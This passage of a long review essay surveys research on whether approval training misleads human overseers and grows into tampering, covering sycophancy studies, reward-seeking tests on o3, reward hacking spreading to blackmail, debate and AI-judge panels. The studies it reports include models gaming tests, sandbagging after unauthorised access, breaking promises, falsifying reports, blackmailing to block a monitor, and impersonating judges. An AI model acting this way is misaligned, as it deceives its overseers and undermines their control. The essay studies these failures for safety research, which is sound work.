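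These results show that a model can learn to target susceptible users, but not how many real users would be susceptible. The researchers decided in advance what the simulated users would reward, and some of these choices were unrealistic. But they found that the model could still target people even when it wasn't told they were gullible. Paid raters should be harder to target because the model usually knows nothing about them individually, but it can still exploit weaknesses that most people share.

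The study can't show whether manipulation makes people worse judges, because the simulated users kept the same standards throughout training. The model learned to exploit weaknesses that were there from the start.

### Studies of sycophancy that leave out people

Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, object that research on sycophancy rarely involves the people whose approval models supposedly seek. Researchers usually tell a model about a user's background, or ask "Are you sure?", and check whether its answer changes. None of the studies in their short review measured how people perceive sycophantic behaviour. Batzner and colleagues would call the measured behaviour "agreeableness bias" unless researchers also test how people react to it.

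*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, *Nature*, 2026), a prominent later study, has the same gap. The researchers rewrote real chatbot replies in a warmer style and trained five models to imitate them. The models' rate of factual and medical errors rose by 7.43 percentage points on average, and by 11.9 points when users said they were sad. When users stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than that of the originals.

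Training three of the models on a cold style had no such effect. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, which suggests that warmth was responsible rather than retraining in general. The warm models did about as well as the originals on most standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, so a developer who relied on those tests might have missed the change.

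People in this study rated how warm the models sounded and checked the automatic scoring. Ibrahim and colleagues didn't test whether users believed the errors, or whether talking to a warm model made them worse at spotting errors elsewhere. They also trained the models on examples, not on approval. Their result shows that a developer can make a model more sycophantic by training it to be friendlier, even without rewarding it for flattery.

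The objection from Batzner and colleagues is fair but limited. How accurately people judge matters most for oversight, and perception is an imperfect measure of that. Someone can notice that a model is flattering them and still approve a wrong answer, or miss the flattery and reject the answer because its facts seem wrong. Wen and colleagues measured this accuracy. Akbulut and colleagues also studied people, but not how well they evaluate an AI's work.

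### The risk of making a model stubborn

If approval training makes models too agreeable, developers could train them to resist pushback. But overseers also need a model to accept their corrections when those corrections are right. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tested whether developers can make models less likely to accept wrong corrections without making them less likely to accept right ones.

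Four small open-weight models answered questions from four datasets. If a model answered correctly, a simulated user suggested a wrong answer and asked whether the model was sure. If it answered incorrectly, it received a note with relevant evidence. Before any further training, the models abandoned between 17% and 74% of their correct answers under pressure. With evidence, they corrected between 54% and 64% of their wrong answers. They did so less often when the user presented the same evidence as their own claim, which is worrying if the user is an overseer trying to correct them.

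Training the models to resist pressure often made them resist evidence too. In the clearest case, Llama-3.1-8B gave way to pressure 32.9 points less often on a fact-checking dataset, but its rate of correcting itself when given evidence fell by about 50 points. Training on both goals together helped, but it failed to improve both in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. Ma and colleagues found that both kinds of change involved many of the same internal components, which may be why the two are hard to separate.

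The results vary between models and may not apply to larger ones, but they suggest that a falling sycophancy score doesn't by itself show that a model has become easier to correct. A developer who looks only at that score could mistake stubbornness for honesty. Even an overseer with good evidence and sound judgement would then have more trouble correcting the model.

### What happens to the judge afterwards

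In the study by Wen and colleagues, training made the models' outputs harder to evaluate. That would be a more accurate description than the researchers' own, which is that people's ability to evaluate weakened. Evaluators judged outputs from before and after training, and most did better on the earlier ones. The researchers report no later test of whether the evaluators had become worse at judging ordinary work.

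Testing for lasting damage would need a different design. One group could spend several weeks rating a model trained on approval, while another rated a model trained on accuracy. Both groups would then judge the same unfamiliar outputs. If the first group missed more errors, rating the approval-trained model would have damaged their judgement, not just fooled them about particular answers. Neither Wen and colleagues' study nor any other described here included such a test, so they provide almost no evidence of lasting damage to human judgement.

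A model that repeatedly fools sound judges could still support the enabling claim, since they would be less likely to catch each act. The human data give a rough estimate of this effect. After the model was trained on the general reward, evaluators still rejected 29.8% of wrong answers. That is about the alert overseer's detection rate in the made-up example, where all twenty independent acts escape 0.08% of the time. At the rejection rate from before training, all twenty would escape about 0.00002% of the time. If tampering were as hard to spot as these answers, approval training would have made it thousands of times more likely that every act escapes, but still very unlikely.

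A single mistaken rating can also have lasting effects. If developers train a reward model on it, the model may go on rewarding similar answers long after the rater has stopped work. The correction channel is then faulty, even though the rater's judgement is as good as ever. Developers can probably repair this more easily than a person's judgement, by discarding the bad ratings and training a new reward model, but someone first has to identify the bad ones.

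## Does pleasing the judge grow into tampering?

Training on mistaken ratings may also change the AI. The growth claim is that a system rewarded for pleasing its judge tends to become one that tampers, even if the judge gets no worse. But a chatbot that only writes answers for raters has no records to alter and no sensors to block, so it never earns a reward by tampering. For the claim to hold, something the chatbot learns from flattery would have to carry over to settings where it can tamper.

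Suppose the bookkeeper has earned bonuses for a year by flattering the owner, and then gets the power to edit old entries in the ledger. The bookkeeper may have come to care about the bonus itself, and will falsify entries if that raises it. Or the bookkeeper may have concluded "I'm a cheat", and will steal even though no bonus depends on it. The bookkeeper may also have learned from the flattery what the owner checks, which would make stealing easier but gives no reason to steal.

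An AI could likewise acquire a drive for reward, a changed self-image or a set of skills. "Self-image" here means the kind of character that an AI's behaviour fits, with no claim about an inner life. The three should leave different traces:

| What carries over | Where the AI should tamper |
|---|---|
| A drive for reward | Where it expects tampering to raise its score |
| A changed self-image | Also where tampering earns nothing |
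| Skills | Only where it has some other reason to |

### Skills that carry over

Wang and colleagues describe reward hacking as an escalation. Models first exploit surface features that raters like, such as length and flattery. They then invent plausible reasoning, exploit the biases of a particular judge, and finally rewrite tests or logs. Wang and colleagues suggest that rewarding shortcuts teaches models a transferable strategy of treating the evaluator as separate from the task.

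They expect flattery to escalate into tampering as models become more capable and are trained harder. But a more capable model with access to the tests might rewrite them without ever having flattered anyone. So even if flattery appeared before tampering, that wouldn't show that learning to flatter led to the tampering.

A model can also use its skill at reading a judge after it has tampered. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* recounts a case from Anthropic's documentation of Claude Mythos. A model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

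### One model, two stories about its grader

A drive for reward is hard to detect because a high score doesn't reveal a model's motives. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looks for this drive by changing what a model believes about its grader, which is whatever scores its output (often an automated check).

Telling the model in a prompt that its grader and its users disagree isn't reliable, because models can be suspicious of such claims. In one trial, a model sided with the users because it thought graders would reward that. The researchers instead had an AI write thousands of fictional documents, such as style guides, training manuals and meeting transcripts, and trained the model on them.

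For one copy of the model, the documents described a grader that rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python, and users who prefer the longer for-loop. For a second copy, the researchers swapped the two preferences. The documents didn't describe how any AI behaves, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. The measure of reward-seeking is

$$\text{gap}=\text{rate}(G_f,D_{\neg f})-\text{rate}(G_{\neg f},D_f)$$

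where each rate is how often a copy uses comprehensions. In the first copy the grader $G$ wants them and the users $D$ don't, and in the second it is the other way round. If the first copy uses comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. The conflict between grader and users is essential. A model that learned only about the grader's taste might reasonably guess that users share it, and write comprehensions to please them.

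The researchers applied this method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader, whether it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. The versions differed much less when two of those other authorities conflicted with each other, so later versions had not just become more responsive to documents in general. On two of the four main tests, though, the increase was smaller and the evidence was mixed.

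Højmark and colleagues then gave the model something more serious to decide. It had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The documents said either that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or the reverse. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* reports how often the model broke its promise:

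| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The pattern was similar when the model had to falsify regulatory reports to avoid bad consequences, so a drive for reward can extend to falsifying records.

But the late version kept its promise more often than the early one when it believed that honesty would be rewarded. Reward-seeking makes a model's honesty depend on what it thinks the grader wants, rather than pushing it towards deceit in general. That may be tolerable while the grader is reliable, but it gives developers little idea of what the model will do once no reliable grader is present, or once the model could control the grading itself.

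### Did pleasing people cause it?

The o3 results show a drive for reward growing during training, but they don't show that pleasing people produced it. Two other experiments bear more directly on this question, and both offer little support for the claim that pleasing the judge grows into tampering.

To check their method, Højmark and colleagues trained one version of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the grader, another to please the users and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please. On the three other tests, the version trained to please users still sided slightly with the grader over the users. The researchers attribute this to weak training, and point out that the version had moved towards the users compared with the original model.

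Training a model to please users made it somewhat more likely to favor users over the grader. If flattery naturally grew into a drive for reward, one might have expected the model to favor the grader instead. This isn't a strong test, because the model learned by imitating examples and was never rewarded for pleasing anyone.

The other experiment used two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on programming tasks by editing the files that contained the tests. With comprehensions as the disputed feature, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original. For the other model, Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points compared with 2. Editing a test file is already a minor form of tampering, so these models had learned to tamper and became more inclined to please their grader, even in how they built lists. The claim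 that pleasing grows into tampering requires influence in the opposite direction.

Højmark and colleagues say that neither cheating nor caring about the grader implies the other. A model can learn to skip difficult tests out of habit, without any notion of a grader, and a reward-seeker can behave well if it expects good behaviour to be rewarded.

All the evidence of growth over time comes from one training run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (December 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers had published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't replicate the effect. This could mean that Olmo's training produced no drive for reward, or that the fictional documents didn't work well on it. The original researchers needed many attempts to get their documents right, and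 warned that a null result on a new model would be hard to interpret.

### Why varied training might favour a drive for reward

If some training runs produce a drive for reward and others don't, it would help to know why. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) approaches the same problem with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. In its simplest form, this is

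$$\Delta\bar T=\operatorname{Cov}(w,T)$$

where $T$ is 1 for a response that has the trait and 0 for one that doesn't, $\bar T$ is the share of responses that have it, and $w$ is the factor by which training multiplies each response's probability. Suppose 20% of a model's answers are flattering, and training makes each of them 1.5 times as likely. The flattering share rises by 0.1, to 30%.

Training can strengthen a trait that merely accompanies whatever earns reward, as in Turner's example of the red goal. If a model's flattering answers are also its most thorough ones, a rater who cares only about thoroughness will make the model more flattering. But training can't select for a trait that no response displays. If the model never tampers during training, then training can produce tampering only indirectly, by favouring something that leads to both flattery and tampering.

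Variety affects which strategies training favours. To see how, suppose a model gets 100 rounds of training, divided equally among several environments. In each environment there is a narrow trick that works nowhere else. Seeking reward in general works everywhere, but starts out a thousand times weaker than each trick. Every round makes the strategies that work in it 1.1 times as strong. After 100 rounds, the balance is as follows:

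| Number of environments | Strength of reward-seeking compared with each trick |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 5.3 |

The total amount of training is the same in every row. As the number of environments grows, each trick gets fewer rounds, but reward-seeking still gets all 100. *Physics of RL* similarly concludes from its own toy model that more variety can make up for a lower initial probability of reward-seeking.

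These numbers are made up, and they assume that whatever the model learns about seeking reward in one environment carries over completely to the others. They also leave out an important alternative to reward-seeking, which is trying to do each task as the developers intended. That works in every environment where the grader is accurate, so variety favours it too, and reward-seeking has an advantage only where graders make mistakes.

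The prediction is a slight problem for the claim that flattery grows into tampering. Flattery is a fairly narrow trick, since it works on people and AI judges but doesn't help a model pass a software test. A model that learns only from conversations should tend to remain a flatterer, while one that also learns from programming and computer use is under more pressure to work out what gets scored, and might then tamper if it had the chance. But the varied training would be the cause, and the model could have developed the same drive if it had learned some other reward hack in conversation instead of flattery.

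### When rewarded cheating changes the rest of a model's behaviour

A drive for reward doesn't easily explain why a model that learned to cheat on programming tests would blackmail someone. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) studied how cheating can spread to other kinds of misbehaviour, building on an earlier experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues. They gave an open model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests. The model could still pass by ending the program before the tests ran, or by recognising each test and returning the expected answer. The prompt hinted at these tricks. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, it was cheating almost every time by the end of training.

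The researchers then looked for misbehaviour unrelated to programming. An automated auditor held a variety of conversations with each model, and an AI judge scored the model on eight kinds of misalignment. In another test, the model learned that a company was about to install a system that could detect misalignment, and it had information it could use to blackmail someone into stopping the installation. In the last test, the model was a trading assistant whose role would expand if one more human colleague was caught breaking the rules, and it had a chance to frame one. The overall score is the average of these ten results.

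Models that learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36 in five runs, clearly higher than models trained on a version of the problems without the loopholes. The training never rewarded blackmail or framing colleagues. One explanation is that the models had learned from ordinary text that people who cheat tend to be untrustworthy in other ways, so training them to cheat also made them act like untrustworthy characters.

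If so, changing what the cheating means to the model should help. Inoculation prompting does this by telling the model during training that the undesired behaviour is acceptable in this case. Someone who breaks into a building because the owner wants to test the locks learns much the same skills as a burglar, but has no reason to think of themselves as one. In the experiment, models trained with such prompts still learned to cheat, but their misalignment scores stayed very close to those of models that had never learned to cheat.

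These models had earned rewards for the same kind of cheating and learned similar tricks. The skills and rewards alone therefore can't explain the wider misbehaviour, and what the prompt said about the cheating must have mattered. This is the best evidence here for the self-image explanation, but it isn't conclusive. Golechha and colleagues (2026) found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompts in the models they tested, as Jose and Stastny acknowledge, and Højmark and colleagues warn that inoculated models can still generalize in undesirable ways.

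### A belief that didn't protect

Developers can add an inoculation prompt only to training they control. Jose and Stastny wanted to know whether a model could instead learn the same lesson in advance. They trained it on about 56,000 fictional documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix weaknesses in their tests.

The model seemed to accept this. It described reward hacking more favourably when asked, stuck to that view in debates and under hostile prompts, and approved more of its own cheating. But after it learned to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 in four runs. All four were worse than every run without the documents ($p=0.008$). The documents had also made the model quicker to start cheating.

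Some of the damage appeared before the model had learned to cheat, because training on the documents alone made it more likely to misbehave in the test about the monitoring system. When the researchers left this test out, the models trained on the documents still did worse ($p=0.016$).

Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents, which were supposed to break the link between cheating and misalignment, strengthened it instead. This fits another of their experiments, in which they trained a model on documents that connected reward hacking with particular ethical views, and the model expressed those views after it learned to cheat. Such documents may be better at creating new associations than at overriding old ones.

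A model's stated opinions can therefore be a poor guide to its behaviour. This model gave the answers its developers wanted about cheating, and still became less trustworthy. It wasn't necessarily deceiving anyone, since what it had learned to say about cheating didn't determine what else it learned when it cheated.

### What this means for treating the failures separately

If inoculation prompts work elsewhere as they did in this experiment, developers can make a rewarded fault less likely to lead to wider misbehaviour, even when they can't prevent the fault itself. MONA removes the incentive for multi-step hacks, whereas an inoculation prompt leaves the incentive in place and changes how the resulting behaviour generalizes.

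Redwood Research makes a related proposal in *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation*. If flawed training is going to give models bad motives, developers could try to make reward hacking lead to a relatively harmless form of reward-seeking rather than a long-term interest in power.

Neither approach would necessarily protect the overseers. Suppose developers tell a chatbot during training that it may say whatever its raters like. Even if this keeps the flattery from spreading into tampering, the chatbot still flatters the raters, and they may still approve wrong answers. Inoculation could therefore make the growth claim false without affecting the enabling claim, because an AI with quite different training could take advantage of the same misled overseers.

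It is also unclear whether inoculation prevents a drive for reward. Jose and Stastny measured misbehaviour in one set of models, and Højmark and colleagues measured loyalty to the grader in another. An inoculated model that never blackmails anyone might still alter its own score if it could. Researchers could test this by teaching inoculated models the two stories about their grader and measuring the difference in behaviour.

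### From cheating on tests to flattering people

Making a program quit before its tests run is clearly cheating, and plenty of human writing portrays cheats as bad people. Flattery can be hard to tell apart from tact and encouragement, and kind people do it all the time. A model rewarded for flattery may therefore be less likely to behave like a villain elsewhere than one rewarded for cheating on tests. But this might not hold for more serious kinds of judge manipulation, such as inventing evidence to support a wrong answer.

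The cheating in these experiments also interferes with an automatic check and doesn't depend on deceiving a person. In that respect it is closer to world tampering than to judge manipulation. The results suggest that one kind of cheating can spread to others, including blackmail to prevent monitoring, but they don't test whether judge manipulation grows into tampering, because the experiments don't start with judge manipulation.

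A little evidence suggests that manipulation of people can occur without spreading to other kinds of misbehavior. In the study by Williams and colleagues, the model that learned to target susceptible users still looked normal on standard tests, though those tests wouldn't have detected a new willingness to tamper. The experiments on sycophancy and reward tampering that Kasneci and Kasneci cite are more relevant. To isolate the effect of flattery, researchers would have to train a model on flattery and no other reward hack.

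A good experiment would start with several copies of a model that can already use a computer, split into three groups. The first group would learn from raters who prefer agreement to accuracy, and the second from raters who reward accuracy. The third would learn from the same kind of rater as the first, but with a prompt saying that pleasing the rater is acceptable in this exercise. None would have a chance to tamper during training. Afterwards, all three groups would do ordinary work on a computer where they could alter logs or scores.

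If the flatterers tampered more than the others, that would directly support the growth claim. Tampering only where it raised a score would suggest a drive for reward, while tampering where it gained nothing would suggest a changed self-image, especially if the third group did less of it. If the flatterers tampered no more than the others until someone told them to, but then hid it better, they had probably just gained skills.

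The researchers would need many trials, because the effect might be small. If a model tampers in 1% of trials, they would need about 300 trials for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. They would also need several training runs for each group, since Jose and Stastny's scores varied considerably between runs of the same kind. They could then train the flattery away and see whether the tampering stopped too.

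## Can other checks survive a misled overseer?

Whatever flattery does to an AI, the harm to oversight depends on who or what else could catch a fault. In the made-up example of twenty acts of tampering, an outside auditor made up for a misled overseer, but only because the auditor's chance of catching each act had nothing to do with the overseer's. Real checks are rarely that separate. Suppose the bookkeeper has won the owner's complete trust. The firm still has some checks left, but most of them need something from the owner:

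| Remaining check | What the owner still has to do |
|---|---|
| A payment to a supplier bounces | Connect it with the bookkeeper instead of accepting an excuse |
| An auditor examines the accounts | Hand over the original records and act on the findings |
| A rival bookkeeper accuses the first one | Decide which of them to believe |
| The tax office finds that the figures don't match | Very little, if the office can investigate by itself |

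### Results that show up anyway

The payment bounces whatever the owner believes, so a bad result is hard to hide with flattery. Results have also corrected errors that whole professions shared. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the aether, a medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light. Most physicists accepted it without much evidence, and gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905.

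This kind of correction works best where people can easily test their ideas, as in physics, and less well in fields like psychology. It also works only if the bad result appears while people are still looking. In the discussion of his 2021 story, Christiano pointed out that the AI behind the Ponzi scheme could predict that its client would be unhappy months later. It went ahead because its training hadn't penalized it for problems discovered that late. People can judge an AI over a longer period, but they still won't catch harm that appears after that period ends.

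### Safety research that is wrong by accident

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute think results may not help with one of the most important uses of AI. A leading proposal for making very advanced AI safe is to have each generation of AI agents do the safety research for the next. At the end of each round, agents and people would estimate the probability that the next agent isn't scheming. If the estimate is high enough, developers would deploy that agent, and it would help assess its successor.

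Bowkis and colleagues argue that the estimate could be badly wrong even if the first agents aren't scheming. Nobody can safely test an AI by giving it real power, so researchers must study substitutes, such as honesty tests, and judge how much these reveal. If people are systematically bad at such judgements, training on their approval will hide errors as well as remove them, as Wentworth warned of RLHF. Agents may also make mistakes that no reviewer would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing the test's purpose to the model taking it.

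The estimate can be wrong even if every piece of research is sound, because the pieces may share an assumption. Suppose ten papers each make it twice as likely that the next agent is safe, starting from even odds. If they are independent, the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten rest on a false assumption and show nothing. The probability is then

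$$0.9\times 0.001+0.1\times 0.5\approx 0.05$$

or about 5%, fifty times higher. Agents with the same weights and training data could easily share such an assumption, and so could human reviewers with the same biases. Asking an agent to pick out the few papers that matter most would make the evidence easier to combine, but then people would depend on the agent's choice.

In most fields, a later experiment would expose the mistake. Here, the next real test may be the deployment of a misaligned AI, which could do irreversible harm before anyone finds the mistake. This argument is persuasive for an AI waiting for one decisive opportunity, but less so for faults that appear early in ordinary use, as GPT-4o's flattery did, because developers can learn from those and revise their methods.

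No agent in this argument intends to deceive anyone, so a perfect lie detector wouldn't help. The argument still supports the claim that corrupting oversight enables later tampering, because honest agents' mistakes could lead people to trust a later AI that tampers.

### How many judges is a panel worth?

Developers could ask several AI judges instead of one, but this helps much less if the judges make the same mistakes. If $k$ judges have errors with an average correlation of $\rho$, the panel is worth about

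$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine AI judges, which makes them worth about 2.2. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured 0.21 among ten, which makes those worth about 3.5. Adding judges doesn't help for long, because the value can never exceed $1/\rho$. At a correlation of 0.39, a thousand judges would be worth fewer than 2.6.

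All nine judges in the first study were wrong on the same 5.1% of items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item in a thousand. An AI that learned to stick to cases like these could get past the whole panel, and training it against the panel's verdicts would push it toward them.

Using judges from different companies is only a partial solution. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer share more errors, but so do models that are individually more accurate. Hossain and colleagues also found the strongest dependence among accurate frontier models, including models from different providers. The judges a developer would most want are therefore among the least independent. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of examples with trusted answers to find the mistakes the judges share. Someone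 has to supply those answers, so it would be wise to collect them before anyone can mislead that person.

### Would a rival AI expose the plot?

A competing AI might have a reason to look for the first one's mistakes. In the comments on Christiano's 2021 story, AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked why all the AIs seemed to be on the same side, fighting people but not one another. This led to the question of why an AI inspector wouldn't expose the plan to seize the cameras, since it could presumably earn a large reward by doing so.

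Christiano replied that the AIs do compete, but mostly in mundane ways, such as marketing rival burger chains. Many of them would also score well in a world where people are deluded, so they may all push towards that world, perhaps without explicit agreement. If inspectors could explain the danger in terms that people understood, people wouldn't need the AIs to be in conflict, because they would already have trained some AIs to explain risks. The story therefore has to assume a plan that doesn't look clearly bad to people even when someone points out every catch. The plan might depend on tiny machines that behave in complicated ways, or on interactions between computer systems that people can't work out and can't feasibly simulate.

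On this account, the inspector's reward depends on the same human judgement that has failed. If people can't tell true warnings from false ones, they have to reward both or neither. An inspector might avoid this problem by making predictions that people can check, such as that a particular camera will fail next Tuesday, but only if the plan has visible early steps. Christiano expected events to become this incomprehensible eventually, but probably not before AI had time to help solve the underlying problem.

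People are already designing a modest version of the inspector. *AIs as Whistleblowers* proposes that AI assistants report misconduct, and describes how one should handle a suspicious change to some software tests. The assistant sees that two senior engineers approved the change, finds a record saying that the old tests were unreliable, confirms that better tests have replaced them, and files no report. This seems sensible, but the first two steps rely on people's earlier conclusions. If the engineers had been misled, only the third step would be an independent check. An inspector may also protect the model it is meant to check. Anthropic lists protecting another model among the failures it has studied in simulations with models from six developers.

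### Debates in front of people who start out wrong

Researchers can already test how well rival AIs explain things to less capable judges. In debate, a method Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AIs defend opposite answers and the judge picks a winner. The hope is that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 507 people, about half of whom started with a false belief about the topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Each person chose between a true and a false statement on a more specific point, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. For comparison, other people questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for an assigned answer whether or not it was true.

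| What people used | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| A debate, then a group vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Both gains from debate were statistically significant ($p=0.028$). But the debate group began 10 points below the adviser group, so the 9-point difference in final scores is probably a fairer measure of debate's advantage than the 16-point gain. An accuracy of 57.6% is also not much better than chance. The researchers wrote the statements themselves and didn't have experts check them.

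Judgements that people made with more confidence after a debate were more likely to be correct. Carro and colleagues found that 75% of judgements made with at least 85% confidence were correct, though only just over a quarter of all judgements met that threshold. Voting helped more than group discussion after the debate, where accuracy stayed at about 62–63%.

Debate may be least helpful to overseers who have been badly misled. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after hearing from a single AI. The benefit was greatest for people who already accepted the scientific consensus. Sceptics changed their minds in similar ways under both methods, although debate reduced their overconfidence.

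A debater can also manipulate the judge. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, wrote debates about four detective stories, with one side accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. They rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a known bias, for example by adding jargon, padding or fallacies, without inventing facts. Among 369 people, the rewrites moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

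Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so a typical piece of jargon probably sways judges less than the jargon in their study did. Only one side used tricks, and a trained opponent might learn to point them out or use its own. But the result shows that a debate can leave a weakness in the judge uncorrected.

### When the judge is another AI

People are too slow to judge most of an AI's training, so developers will often want an AI judge. Carro and colleagues tested debate with AI judges and got mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, from 72% to 48%. They also instructed some judges to hold a false belief about the topic. Debate lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy in this role from 13% to 8% but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 4% to 20%. The researchers had told these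 judges both to answer from the assigned viewpoint and to give it up for strong reasons, so the results may partly reflect which instruction each model followed.

Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judges, did poorly at correcting one another's mistakes. When a judge disagreed with the other two, it gave up a correct answer 26% of the time but adopted a correct one only 18% of the time. In panels of seven judges drawn from different models, judges in the minority gave up correct answers 11% of the time and adopted them 28% of the time. Those panels also had more varied personas, so it isn't clear whether the variety of models or of personas helped.

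All these judges looked at finished debates. Staying accurate is harder for a judge when another AI trains against its verdicts. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested a judge under these conditions at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model in the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve mathematics problems. A weaker model, Flash Lite, judged whether each solution was correct and stayed fixed throughout training. In the debate version, the model also learned to act as a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution.

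Without a critic, the model soon learned to fool the judge by writing comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, it did so in about 90% of its solutions, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts tracked the truth for much longer, and the model's accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed there. The peak was 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers trained on the true answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the two. Preventing the collapse in accuracy is probably more useful, because developers who lack true answers can't tell when to stop training.

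This is the best evidence here that an opponent can protect a fallible judge from an AI that is learning to exploit it, but the setup needed careful design. In early experiments, the critic won almost every time by writing at length, so the researchers limited it to 150 words. With a weaker judge, the critic invented quotations and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the first player reply improved the judge's verdicts, though that player also resorted to capital letters and accusations.

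Kenton and colleagues think that critics will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They also warn that debate may work less well on questions without a clear right answer, the kind that worries Bowkis and colleagues. Debate was designed to break a claim into steps that a judge can check, but Bowkis and colleagues doubt that it can combine many uncertain pieces of evidence that depend on one another.

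Another condition is that the critic must know more than the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Carro et al., 2026) found that debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In 14 of the study's 20 setups, at least 70% of the judge's errors were approvals of wrong answers, the kind of error that lets a fault through.

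### Persuasion that looks like conversation

Manipulation could take years, far longer than a debate of a few speeches. In the discussion of the 2021 story, Wei Dai imagined telling an AI to talk to Christiano in Dai's name for as long as it took to convert him to some moral theory. Each message could be something Dai might have written anyway, so it is unclear how a filter could distinguish this from an ordinary conversation about ethics.

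Christiano answered that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much skill as composing one. If the attacker's AI can predict that a message will lead him into error, an equally capable AI on his side can predict it too, and can then warn him or give less weight to what he says after reading the message. People could also ignore strangers, or require a deposit from anyone who wanted their attention.

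Some made-up numbers show where this defence might fail. Suppose each ordinary remark shifts Christiano's confidence in the theory by a random amount, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one unit. For each message, the attacker's AI drafts five such remarks and sends the most persuasive. This raises his confidence by about 1.16 units per message, or 23 units after twenty messages. An honest conversation of the same length would rarely shift it by more than 9 units either way, so a filter should detect the difference.

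But using the filter requires knowing that honest remarks would average zero. If the theory is right, honest remarks might favour it just as strongly as the attacker's do, and the filter has no access to the four drafts the attacker threw away. Christiano acknowledged this gap but thought it would matter only when the right answer depended on something that other people knew and he and his AI didn't.

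Dai used philosophy as an example because nobody has a reliable way to tell good philosophical reasoning from bad. Dai also considered a filter that flags anything the real Dai would be unlikely to say, but saw that it would make anyone who sincerely changed their mind in an unexpected way look compromised. Christiano said he had a different kind of filter in mind, and would rather people put off the hardest moral questions until the period of rapid change was over. He compared the whole problem to computer security, and thought it didn't seem especially hard in principle but might still be too hard for civilization to cope with.

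Overseers would find it easier to judge questions with checkable answers, such as whether a log is accurate. But Christiano's defence needs an AI that is about as capable as the attacker's and really works for the person it protects. It offers little help if an AI has already misled the overseer about which AI to trust.

### People outside the developer

Outsiders who are harmed depend least on the developer's judgement. Hugging Face's own monitoring flagged the 2026 attack on its systems, regardless of what OpenAI's staff believed. Outside investigators usually need more help from the developer. METR's investigators, for example, relied on OpenAI's transcripts.

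Outsiders may also find a fault they can't fix. Hugging Face could shut the agents out of its own systems, but only OpenAI could retrain or withdraw the model. Unless a court or regulator can force the developer to act, fixing the fault still depends on the people who were misled.

Users are by far the largest group of outsiders, but they talk to the same model as the developer's staff. Many users recognised GPT-4o's flattery because it was crude. A subtler model could win over the staff and the public in the same way, and their agreement would then be little better as evidence than the agreement of the nine AI judges.

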